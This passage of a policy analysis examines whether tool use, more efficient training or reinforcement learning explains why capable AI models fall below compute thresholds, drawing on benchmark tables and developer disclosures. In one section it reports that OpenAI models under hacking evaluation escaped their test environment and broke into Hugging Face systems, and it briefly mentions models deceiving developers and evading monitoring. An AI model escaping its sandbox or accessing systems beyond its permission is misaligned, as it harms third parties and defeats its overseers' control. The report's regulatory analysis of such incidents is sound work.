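Fang and colleagues then applied the same curve to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, adding one technique at a time. Self-consistency takes a majority vote over several attempts. In the last row, each attempt also gets a more varied set of documents.

| Method | MMLU score | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 71.6% | 1 |
| Self-consistency only | 75.3% | 2.10 |
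| Retrieval | 76.6% | 2.78 |
| Retrieval and reranking | 77.7% | 3.56 |
| Retrieval, reranking and self-consistency | 81.0% | 8.14 |
| All of these with varied documents | 82.1% | 11.10 |

The 3.56-fold gain is close to the 4-fold gain of the 36.8-billion-parameter model, which had almost the same score without retrieval. So a model's starting score seems to predict its gain better than its parameter count does. Reranked retrieval adds 6.1 points and self-consistency adds 3.7. Together they add 9.4, nearly the sum of the two, so there is little sign of the diminishing returns that Davidson and colleagues expected.

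Fang and colleagues describe the combined gain as at least 11-fold. They argue that a small model trained on as much text as Llama would need even more compute to improve than the curve implies. But much of the 11-fold gain comes from repeated attempts, which use extra inference compute and are not a tool.

The multiplier applies to the compute at which the curve reaches Llama's unaided score, about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta used more, about 7.2 × 10^23, because it deliberately trained the model for longer than was efficient. Retrieval and reranking multiply the lower figure by 3.56, to about 7.3 × 10^23, so they only bring Llama level with a better-balanced model that took about the same compute to train. The full 11-fold gain takes it to about 2.3 × 10^24, roughly three times the figure a regulator would count. This comparison is rough because Meta used different training data, but it shows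 that multiplying a model's counted compute by 11 could easily overstate the effect.

### Knowledge that pretraining failed to absorb

Retrieval helped Fang and colleagues' smallest model even when the store held no new text. With a store made up of exactly the documents it had trained on, the model scored 58.6%, compared with 48.7% without retrieval and 60.6% with the full store. The training documents alone therefore gave over four-fifths of the full store's gain.

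Copied test questions don't explain the result either. Fang and colleagues found 14.1% of the MMLU questions in their data, but removing the overlapping documents made little difference to the score. They also found 32% of the questions from Math-500, a set of competition problems. Removing the overlap there noticeably reduced the gain but left a meaningful improvement.

In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) found much the same with smaller models. They trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters and compared retrieving from unseen text with retrieving from training text. For models of 728 million parameters and above, training text gave 72–92% of the benefit of unseen text. The advantage of unseen text was largest for lightly trained models and mostly vanished with more training.

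So after training on a document once or twice, a model still can't recall much of its content. Some of that content may never have entered the parameters, while some may be stored there but hard to recall without a prompt. These experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities. In either case, the gain would shrink as models grow if larger models absorb more and recall it more reliably. A better training method would also shrink the gain, because it would leave less for the store to supply.

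Retrieval helps much more with obscure facts. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, and 74.0% with retrieval and reranking. Expressing a gain that large as a compute multiplier would mean very little. The score also depended heavily on the quality of the store. Two stores built from June 2025 versions of Wikipedia gave scores of 59.1% and 69.0%, and the higher-scoring one came from software that kept more of the tables and information boxes. For questions like these, a regulator would learn more from inspecting the store than from the model's training compute.

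### How much a model needs to know first

In early experiments, very small models often gained nothing from tools, so smaller models do not always gain more. Schick and colleagues repeated the Toolformer experiment with four GPT-2 models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The models benefited from tools only from around 775 million parameters, except that Wikipedia search also helped smaller models, possibly because it is easy to use. Above that size, the models improved both at solving problems alone and at using tools, so the benefit was still large at 6.7 billion parameters.

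The minimum depends on the task. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built MassiveDS, a store of 1.4 trillion tokens. With it, Llama 2 7B's score on trivia questions rose from 64.1% to 77.0%, above both Llama 2 13B and the newer Llama 3 8B without retrieval. Its score rose only from 45.8% to 49.3% on MMLU, and from 36.6% to 39.4% on medical exam questions. On those two tests, no amount of retrieved text let the smaller model overtake the larger one.

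Shao and colleagues also tested Pythia, an older family of models with up to 12 billion parameters. The Pythia models gained substantially on trivia, where the answer is usually in the retrieved passage, but scored close to chance on MMLU and the medical questions with or without the store. The OLMo models, which had more and better training data, gained on both kinds of question. A model apparently learns to copy an answer out of a passage early in training, but needs much more training before it can reason about what it reads.

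Whether small models gain more can depend on how researchers score the answers. Singh and colleagues found that retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer most for small, lightly trained models. But when the models had to pick one answer from several, accuracy generally rose most for larger, more heavily trained ones. A passage about the right topic can raise the probability a small model assigns to the correct answer and still leave a wrong answer more probable. Accuracy seems the better guide for a regulator, since a user acts on the answer the model gives.

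*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports a much worse result. It gave each model questions the model couldn't answer alone, along with a passage guaranteed to contain the answer. A 7-billion-parameter model then answered 14.6% correctly, a 1.5-billion-parameter model 10.0% and a 360-million-parameter model none. It is plausible that larger models do better, but 14.6% is probably too low as a general estimate. Llama 3.1 8B is only slightly larger than the 7-billion-parameter model, and it rose from almost zero to 74% on SimpleQA with passages that didn't always contain the answer. Part of the difference may be that the 2026 paper counted only answers that exactly matched the expected wording.

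### Searching through code

Tools for programmers show why small and large models gain different amounts. Bellam (2026), in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, gave models 500 descriptions of software faults and asked them to find the functions that needed changing. Every model could read files and search for exact words. In the main comparison, Bellam added a search by meaning and a map of how parts of the program connect. The scores for Alibaba's Qwen3 models were:

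| Model | Basic tools | With the added tools | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3% | 7.2% | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.9% | 16.6% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.4% | 21.4% | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 22.5% | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.2% | 35.4% | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 31.4% | 2.6 |

Alibaba trained these models on similar amounts of text, so their sizes roughly indicate their relative training compute. With the added tools, the 1.7B model slightly beat the 8B model without them, which implies a gain equivalent to about 4 times the training compute. The gain was between 2-fold and 4-fold for the 4B model and less than 2-fold for the 8B model, so the two scored almost the same with the tools. The 14B model, which had scored just below the 32B model, scored 4 points above it when both had the tools. Here the added tools did change the ranking, but only between models that differed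 in size by a factor of about two.

The tools did not make up for a larger difference in model size. Before running the tests, Bellam set a standard for judging whether the 4B model with the added tools matched the 32B model without them. On a larger set of 1,250 tasks, the 4B model scored 4.6 points lower and did not meet that standard.

Bellam also replaced the results of the added tools with random parts of the same program. Most models then did no better than with the basic tools, and two small ones did worse. So the useful information caused the gain, and irrelevant results can mislead a small model.

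Two opposing effects explain the pattern. Large models need the added tools less. With basic tools alone, the 32B model came across all the relevant code in 63% of its runs, compared with 37% for the 4B model and 27% for the 1.7B. But large models make better use of what they find. When Bellam gave each model the relevant lines directly, the 32B model's score rose by 21 points, the 4B model's by 16 and the 1.7B model's by only 7.

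Which effect is larger depends on the tools the models start with. In a second setup, Bellam gave the models only a command line, and the 32B model searched much less effectively with it. Adding the tools then raised its score by 10.2 points, nearly as much as the 4B model's 12.8. A large model may therefore gain little only because the software it already had was good.

### Small models trained to use tools

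Bellam tested models as their developers released them, but further training can teach a small model to use tools better. In *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*, Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic (2025) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters to repair faulty Python programs. The models operated a tool step by step instead of reasoning at length in words, which let even models this small make good use of extra computation.

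*Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (Zhou, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model with a larger one on choosing the right tools from a very large collection. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B outperformed Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick has 402 billion parameters, about fifty times as many, but it is a mixture-of-experts model with only about 17 billion active parameters, so the difference in training compute is far less than fiftyfold. Qwen3-8B had also been trained on this particular skill.

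Small specialist models have also done well on web research. Wizwand's *Autonomous Agent Problem Solving on Humanity's Last Exam* lists scores from November 2025 on a set of very hard academic questions. Tongyi-DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter model trained to search, scored 32.9%. DeepSeek-V3.1, a general model many times its size, scored 29.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 35.2%. The larger models probably also had tools, because the listing covers autonomous agents.

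But size still helped among the specially trained models. The 72-billion-parameter version of the search agent MiroThinker scored 37.7%, while the 30-billion-parameter version scored 33.4%. The results suggest that a small model with special training can overtake a large model without it. They are weaker evidence that the small model would keep its lead if the large one had the same training.

*Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) found that small models with good retrieval could approach the performance of larger systems on scholarly questions that call for cited answers. It still describes retrieval and model size as complementary. Longer and noisier retrieved text harmed small models more than large ones, so small models depend more on access to a good search system.

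### Current frontier models with and without tools

Developers of leading models don't generally publish their training compute, so this section has to use a model's score without tools as a proxy for its size. Two tests have recent scores both with and without tools.

One is Humanity's Last Exam, the set of academic questions in Wizwand's list. Vellum, a software company, reproduced Anthropic's figures for three of Anthropic's own models. An online summary of Anthropic's testing, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, covers a fourth, Claude Mythos Preview. That model's tools included web search and code execution, and Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the exam.

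The other comes from *The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026), which asked models to construct mathematical objects, such as the largest possible network that obeys certain rules. A score of 100 means a model's constructions matched the reference solutions on average, and better constructions can score higher.

| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% |
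| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% |
| The Endless Exam | GPT-6 Astra | 91.9 | 143.2 |
| The Endless Exam | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 180.1 |
| The Endless Exam | GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.9 | 119.4 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the strongest of the four models gained the least from tools. Tools reduced the range of the models' scores from 4.3 points to 1.4. Fang and colleagues found the same narrowing with retrieval, but the four models tested here all come from one developer and had similar scores without tools.

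Astra scored 2.6 times as high as Luna on the Endless Exam when neither had tools, but only 1.2 times as high when both did. Luna with tools also outscored Astra without them. Luna probably closed much of the gap by looking things up. For 30 of the 69 problems, the reference was the best published construction. With tools, Astra matched 29 of these and Luna matched 23, but neither beat any. A search can supply nothing better than the published record, and both weak and strong models can reach that limit.

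Zhang generated the reference solutions for the other 39 problems with ordinary algorithms, so models had more room to beat them. Opus 5.5, which had the middle starting score, gained the most on these problems. Its average rose from 0.79 to 2.43 times the reference, while Luna's rose from 0.42 to 1.37 and Astra's from 1.04 to 1.76. Most of Opus's lead came from two kinds of problem, and Zhang ran each problem only once.

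The comparison also overstates the effect of tools alone, because the models with tools could work for up to two hours with no token limit, while those without tools were limited to 128,000 tokens per answer.

### Tasks that need long planning

The narrowing may not carry over to tasks that take many steps, because small differences in reliability build up. If every step must succeed, a model that gets 99% of steps right will finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time, while one that gets 95% right will finish it 0.6% of the time. If the task requires operating a computer, neither model could start it without tools, so the more reliable model gains far more from having them.

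OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the model with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which belongs to Google's faster and cheaper line. The two are almost level on the exam questions in GPQA Diamond, where Astra scores 96.0% and Flash 95.3%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line, Astra scores 57.9% and Flash 19.1%. A regulator who compared the two only on exam questions would miss this gap.

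But in the same announcement, Astra and Flash score almost the same on DeepSWE, a software engineering test (74.1% and 73.8%). Long tasks don't always favour the more powerful model, and targeted training on programming may be enough to close the gap.

Strong models can also gain a great deal from better software on long tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which models explore unfamiliar environments and work out their rules. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard scaffold that let it carry notes forward, and 99.9% with one that preserved its earlier reasoning between steps and condensed long histories. The second run cost $19,000 and the first $26,000, so extra spending doesn't explain the improvement.

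That is a much larger gain than any of the four Claude models got from tools on Humanity's Last Exam, but there is no matching result for a small model. The scaffold might help a weaker model just as much, or its preserved reasoning might contain too many mistakes to be useful. To settle this, researchers would need an experiment like the one by Fang and colleagues, with models of several sizes from one family attempting long tasks with and without the same tools.

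## Whether tools explain the capable models found below the threshold

Critics of compute thresholds can now point to two real cases, as well as experiments, that look like the failure they predicted. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which puts some of the world's most capable models below California's threshold. That July, OpenAI models had left a test environment and entered another company's servers, and California decided that its AI law didn't require a report. But developers had also found more efficient ways to train models and had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, so tools may not be the main reason that such capable models fall below the threshold.

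### What Anthropic disclosed

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises a 4 December post on X by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. McCandlish said that outsiders tend to overestimate Anthropic's training compute. He said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, that some took far less, and that some of the models below that figure advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, made the same statement in a longer post that day, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Four days earlier, David Sacks had put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP.

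The figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a clarification from McCandlish reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. California counts those stages too, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), so Anthropic didn't get below 10^26 by leaving out reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether the figure includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the EU would count.

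Anthropic hasn't identified the models. "Most" allows for exceptions, which could be the most capable ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that several versions of Claude Opus 4 are below 10^26, possibly along with Opus 5, and that the Mythos and Fable models are above it. Before the announcement, he had guessed 3 × 10^26 for Opus 4. If his new guess is right, an outsider who follows the subject closely had put Opus 4 on the wrong side of the threshold.

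A frontier-level model trained with so little compute can still be expensive to develop. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use large amounts of it. But he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, even with no limit on the pace of its research.

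The legal effect is mostly in the United States. California requires a transparency report for each new model above 10^26, according to the National Law Review, but not for a model below that threshold, however capable. The EU's lower threshold probably covers many of the models below California's. McCandlish expects the 10^25 threshold that Anthropic wants in the US to cover more Claude models, which suggests that some are between 10^25 and 10^26.

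### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities internally when the models got out of the test environment and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) calls this the most prominent in a series of AI safety incidents over a few months.

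Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the hack didn't meet the reporting threshold in Senate Bill 53. The state may have meant the models' training compute, which would make the incident a real example of a compute threshold failing to cover dangerous models. But it may have meant the harm they caused, in which case the incident is hardly evidence about compute thresholds.

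According to IT之家's summary, McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 compute threshold alone had left the incident outside the rules. But he also said that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data, so he isn't a first-hand source on how much compute OpenAI used. He may have learned the amount from OpenAI or the state.

The definition of harm alone could have excluded the incident. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Under the Act, loss of control of a frontier model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Most of the other categories depend on catastrophic risk, which an analysis for the California Assembly describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The closest fit might be the category for models that deceive their developer to get around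 its controls, but it also requires a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in to part of one company's infrastructure would probably meet none of these conditions.

The harm definition is therefore the safer explanation, because it would apply whether the models were above or below 10^26. If both obstacles applied, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have brought the models under the law, but OpenAI still wouldn't have had to report what they did.

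Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted his original version, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. These duties might well have helped in July. However, SB 1047 also applied only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, so it wouldn't have covered these models if they were trained with less.

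Newsom responded to the year's events with an executive order on 18 September. According to Moses, the order directed state agencies to recommend rules on independent verification, embedded auditors, emergency shutdown and expanded incident reporting. Expanded reporting would address the harm definition, but it would apply to models below 10^26 only if the state also changed which models the law covers.

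Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the incident was reportable under the EU AI Act, and OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. They warn that future incidents may not be reportable. We can't tell from the EU result why the incident wasn't reportable under California's law, because the EU law has both a lower compute threshold and a definition of a serious incident that also includes serious harm to property.

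Tools were necessary for the break-in, since a model that can only write text can't enter anybody's server. But every model in a hacking evaluation can run commands, including the many that never escape. Tools can explain why these models succeeded only if they had better tools than the models that failed, or used the same tools better. In the second case, the difference comes mostly from training.

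### Three ways to get more capability from less compute

More efficient training, reinforcement learning and tools can all make a model more capable than its training compute suggests. They have different effects on the numbers that developers report:

| Cause | Effect on counted training compute | Effect on pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient pretraining | Reduces the amount needed for a given result | Lowers loss for the same compute |
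| Reinforcement learning | Adds to the total | None |
| Tools connected after training | None | None |

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale. Developers measure loss before they teach the model to solve problems or give it tools and retrieval.

Reinforcement learning belongs in the table because a unit of compute can add more capability there than in pretraining. That compute still counts toward the threshold, so the threshold can miss the result only because the developer reached it with fewer operations than regulators expected.

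Distillation complicates the comparison because the compute counted for a small model excludes the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. The small model might therefore look as if it was trained more efficiently.

### The loss data from OpenAI and Anthropic

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published loss figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5. He wanted developers to adopt common limits based partly on loss, and to stay within each limit until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes his view that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the help the figures would give competitors.

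Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own figures. He also compared loss with a capability score, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This index puts many benchmarks on a common scale of difficulty and combines the results into one number for each model, as the notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain. The fullest account of the figures is in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese news report:

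| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

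Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss figures aren't comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data, which for OpenAI is a fixed sample of its own code. The capability scores are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configurations.

### Evidence for more efficient training

Loss is useful here because tools can't lower it. A model's loss falls only when its pretraining improves, through more compute, better data or a better method.

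The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has recently fallen much faster than before. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The fit doesn't separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs, because OpenAI didn't publish the compute for each model.

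Anthropic's disclosure provides part of the missing information. Its models' loss fell steeply in 2026, though most of the new models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Opus models are smaller than Fable models, yet Opus 5.5 had a lower loss than Fable 5.1, released a month earlier. Anthropic might have trained the smaller model for longer, but Nesov takes the result as a sign of better pretraining methods. He estimates that the methods new in 2026 have about the same effect as tripling compute.

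McCandlish and Kaplan also credit much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Older evidence also makes this plausible. Pistillo and colleagues cite a rate of algorithmic progress equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 would perform like one trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2024. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would then miss models as capable as some it would have covered in mid-2024, even if no model used tools.

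### Evidence for reinforcement learning

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 had identical losses, which fits Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o using less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o.

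OpenAI pretrained GPT-4.5 on a much larger scale than GPT-4o, which lowered its loss by 0.028 and raised its score by 10 points. The extra training and longer reasoning in o1 raised the score by 15.5 points without changing the loss. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was clearly more capable.

Anthropic's models followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. The three Claude Sonnet models from 3.5 to 3.7 had the same loss, and the last scored 10.5 points higher than the first.

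These comparisons are good evidence that much of a model's capability comes from what developers do after pretraining, but they don't show how much comes from reinforcement learning alone. Any improvement after pretraining, such as better fine-tuning examples, longer reasoning at run time, a better scaffold, or tools, would produce the same result in the table.

The index can't separate these causes either, because it gives each model a single score rather than separate scores with and without tools. OpenAI also trained o3 to use tools during reinforcement learning. If a benchmark let o3 run code, part of its gain would come from the interpreter and part from training that helps only when an interpreter is available.

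The order in which the models appeared gives a rough upper limit on how much tools contributed. OpenAI introduced broad tool use to its reasoning models with o3, so tools probably contributed little to the 15.5-point gain from GPT-4o to o1. The remaining 6.5 points, from o1 to o3, are about 30% of the whole gain. Tools can't account for all of those points, since OpenAI also increased its reinforcement-learning compute tenfold while developing o3. Tools therefore probably account for well under a third of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 on this index, though their share might be larger on an index with more long tasks.

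The relationship between loss and score is too unstable to predict a model's score from its loss and attribute the rest to later stages. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points more than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower. The next gain, from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, was almost the same size, but the loss fell by 0.011. METR likewise found that improvement in OpenAI's capability scores hadn't sped up as much as improvement in its loss.

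### Why a limit on loss wouldn't account for tools

If training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability, regulators could use pretraining loss instead. Mowshowitz quotes a METR researcher who thinks loss is a much better measure than compute, because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. A limit on loss would cover an efficiently trained model that fell below a compute threshold.

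But it would not address tools, and it would be worse than a compute threshold at detecting reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning adds to the compute total.

Kaplan has two further objections. A developer can make a model's loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing the final stage of pretraining, because customers don't buy a model for its loss. A limit would also encourage developers to put smaller base models through more intense reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think developers could game the measure, but they would still support a limit as one part of a larger set of rules.

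Anthropic wants to keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model, such as its capability score and its ability to evade monitoring. A capability score can include the effect of tools only if the testers turn them on.

### How much of the failure belongs to tools

The best available evidence on the Claude models comes from Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Opus 5 scored 56.6% without tools. In November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 35.2%, probably with tools. Opus 5, the newer model, therefore scored 21 points higher even without tools, and tools added another 7. The two results come from different testers, and Opus 5 may not be among the models below 10^26. Still, tools seem unlikely to be the main reason that Claude models answer such questions well.

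Tools are an even weaker explanation for why a model below the threshold matches one above it. Developers connect their largest models to search engines and interpreters too, and in the experiments with retrieval and code search, smaller models usually gained only modestly more than larger ones, if they gained more at all. More efficient training and better reinforcement learning can give one developer's smaller model an advantage, because rivals may lack the same methods. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals.

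Tools matter more for the absolute level of danger. A model that can find a flaw in a server is more dangerous if it can also send commands, however little compute was used to train it. In the Hugging Face incident, the models probably couldn't have got out without tools, and weaker models with the same tools probably couldn't have either, so it would be misleading to attribute a particular percentage of the escape to tools.

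Most of the capability Anthropic disclosed in models below the threshold is probably due to improvements in training that the threshold was not adjusted for. Tools may have contributed, but nobody has shown that any of these models would have been harmless without them. If better training is the main cause, regulators could fix much of the problem by lowering the threshold regularly as training improves, although they would still have to guess how much capability tools add.

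### A comparison that would isolate tools

Published comparisons of weak and strong testing usually change several things at once. In Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, for example, low and high elicitation differ in scaffolds, tools and prompts.

A better experiment would change one thing at a time. Suppose a developer takes one pretrained model, makes a copy that has been through reinforcement learning, and tests both versions with and without tools. These scores are invented:

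| Version | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20 | 24 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40 | 60 |

Together, the two changes add 40 points. Tools seem to add 4 of those points, or 10% of the gain, if the developer adds them first, and 20 points, or 50%, if it adds them last. Both figures are valid because reinforcement learning taught the model to use its tools, so 16 of the points exist only when both changes are present. A regulator who asked what share of the gain was due to tools would need all four scores to understand the answer.

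If models became dangerous at a score of 50, this model would be dangerous only with tools, and a training-compute threshold that missed it would have failed in the way critics describe. But the version before reinforcement learning scores 24 with the same tools, so the model needs both the tools and the better training to reach 50.

To include efficient pretraining, the developer would repeat the experiment with a second base model, trained with the same compute but older methods. The developer would also need two kinds of reinforcement learning, one with tools and one without, using the same number of operations. Otherwise a model trained with an interpreter would be at an unfair disadvantage when tested without one. The full experiment would have 12 conditions: two base models, each given no reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning with tools, or reinforcement learning without tools,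 and then tested both with and without tools.

Every version should have the same limit on inference compute, including the tokens it uses to read search results. For hacking tasks, a bare command line would have to replace the no-tools condition. The developer would then publish each version's training compute, so that a regulator could compare the effect of tools with the effect of moving a threshold.

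Training two new base models at 5 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $70 million in chip rental at 2024 prices. Testing existing models would be cheaper. OpenAI could test GPT-4o, o1 and o3 with and without the same tools to see how much of the 22-point gain remains without them. It could also rerun the July evaluation in a sealed copy of the network, giving older models the same tools and time. If a model trained with as much compute but without the newer methods never escaped, the tools alone couldn't explain the escape.
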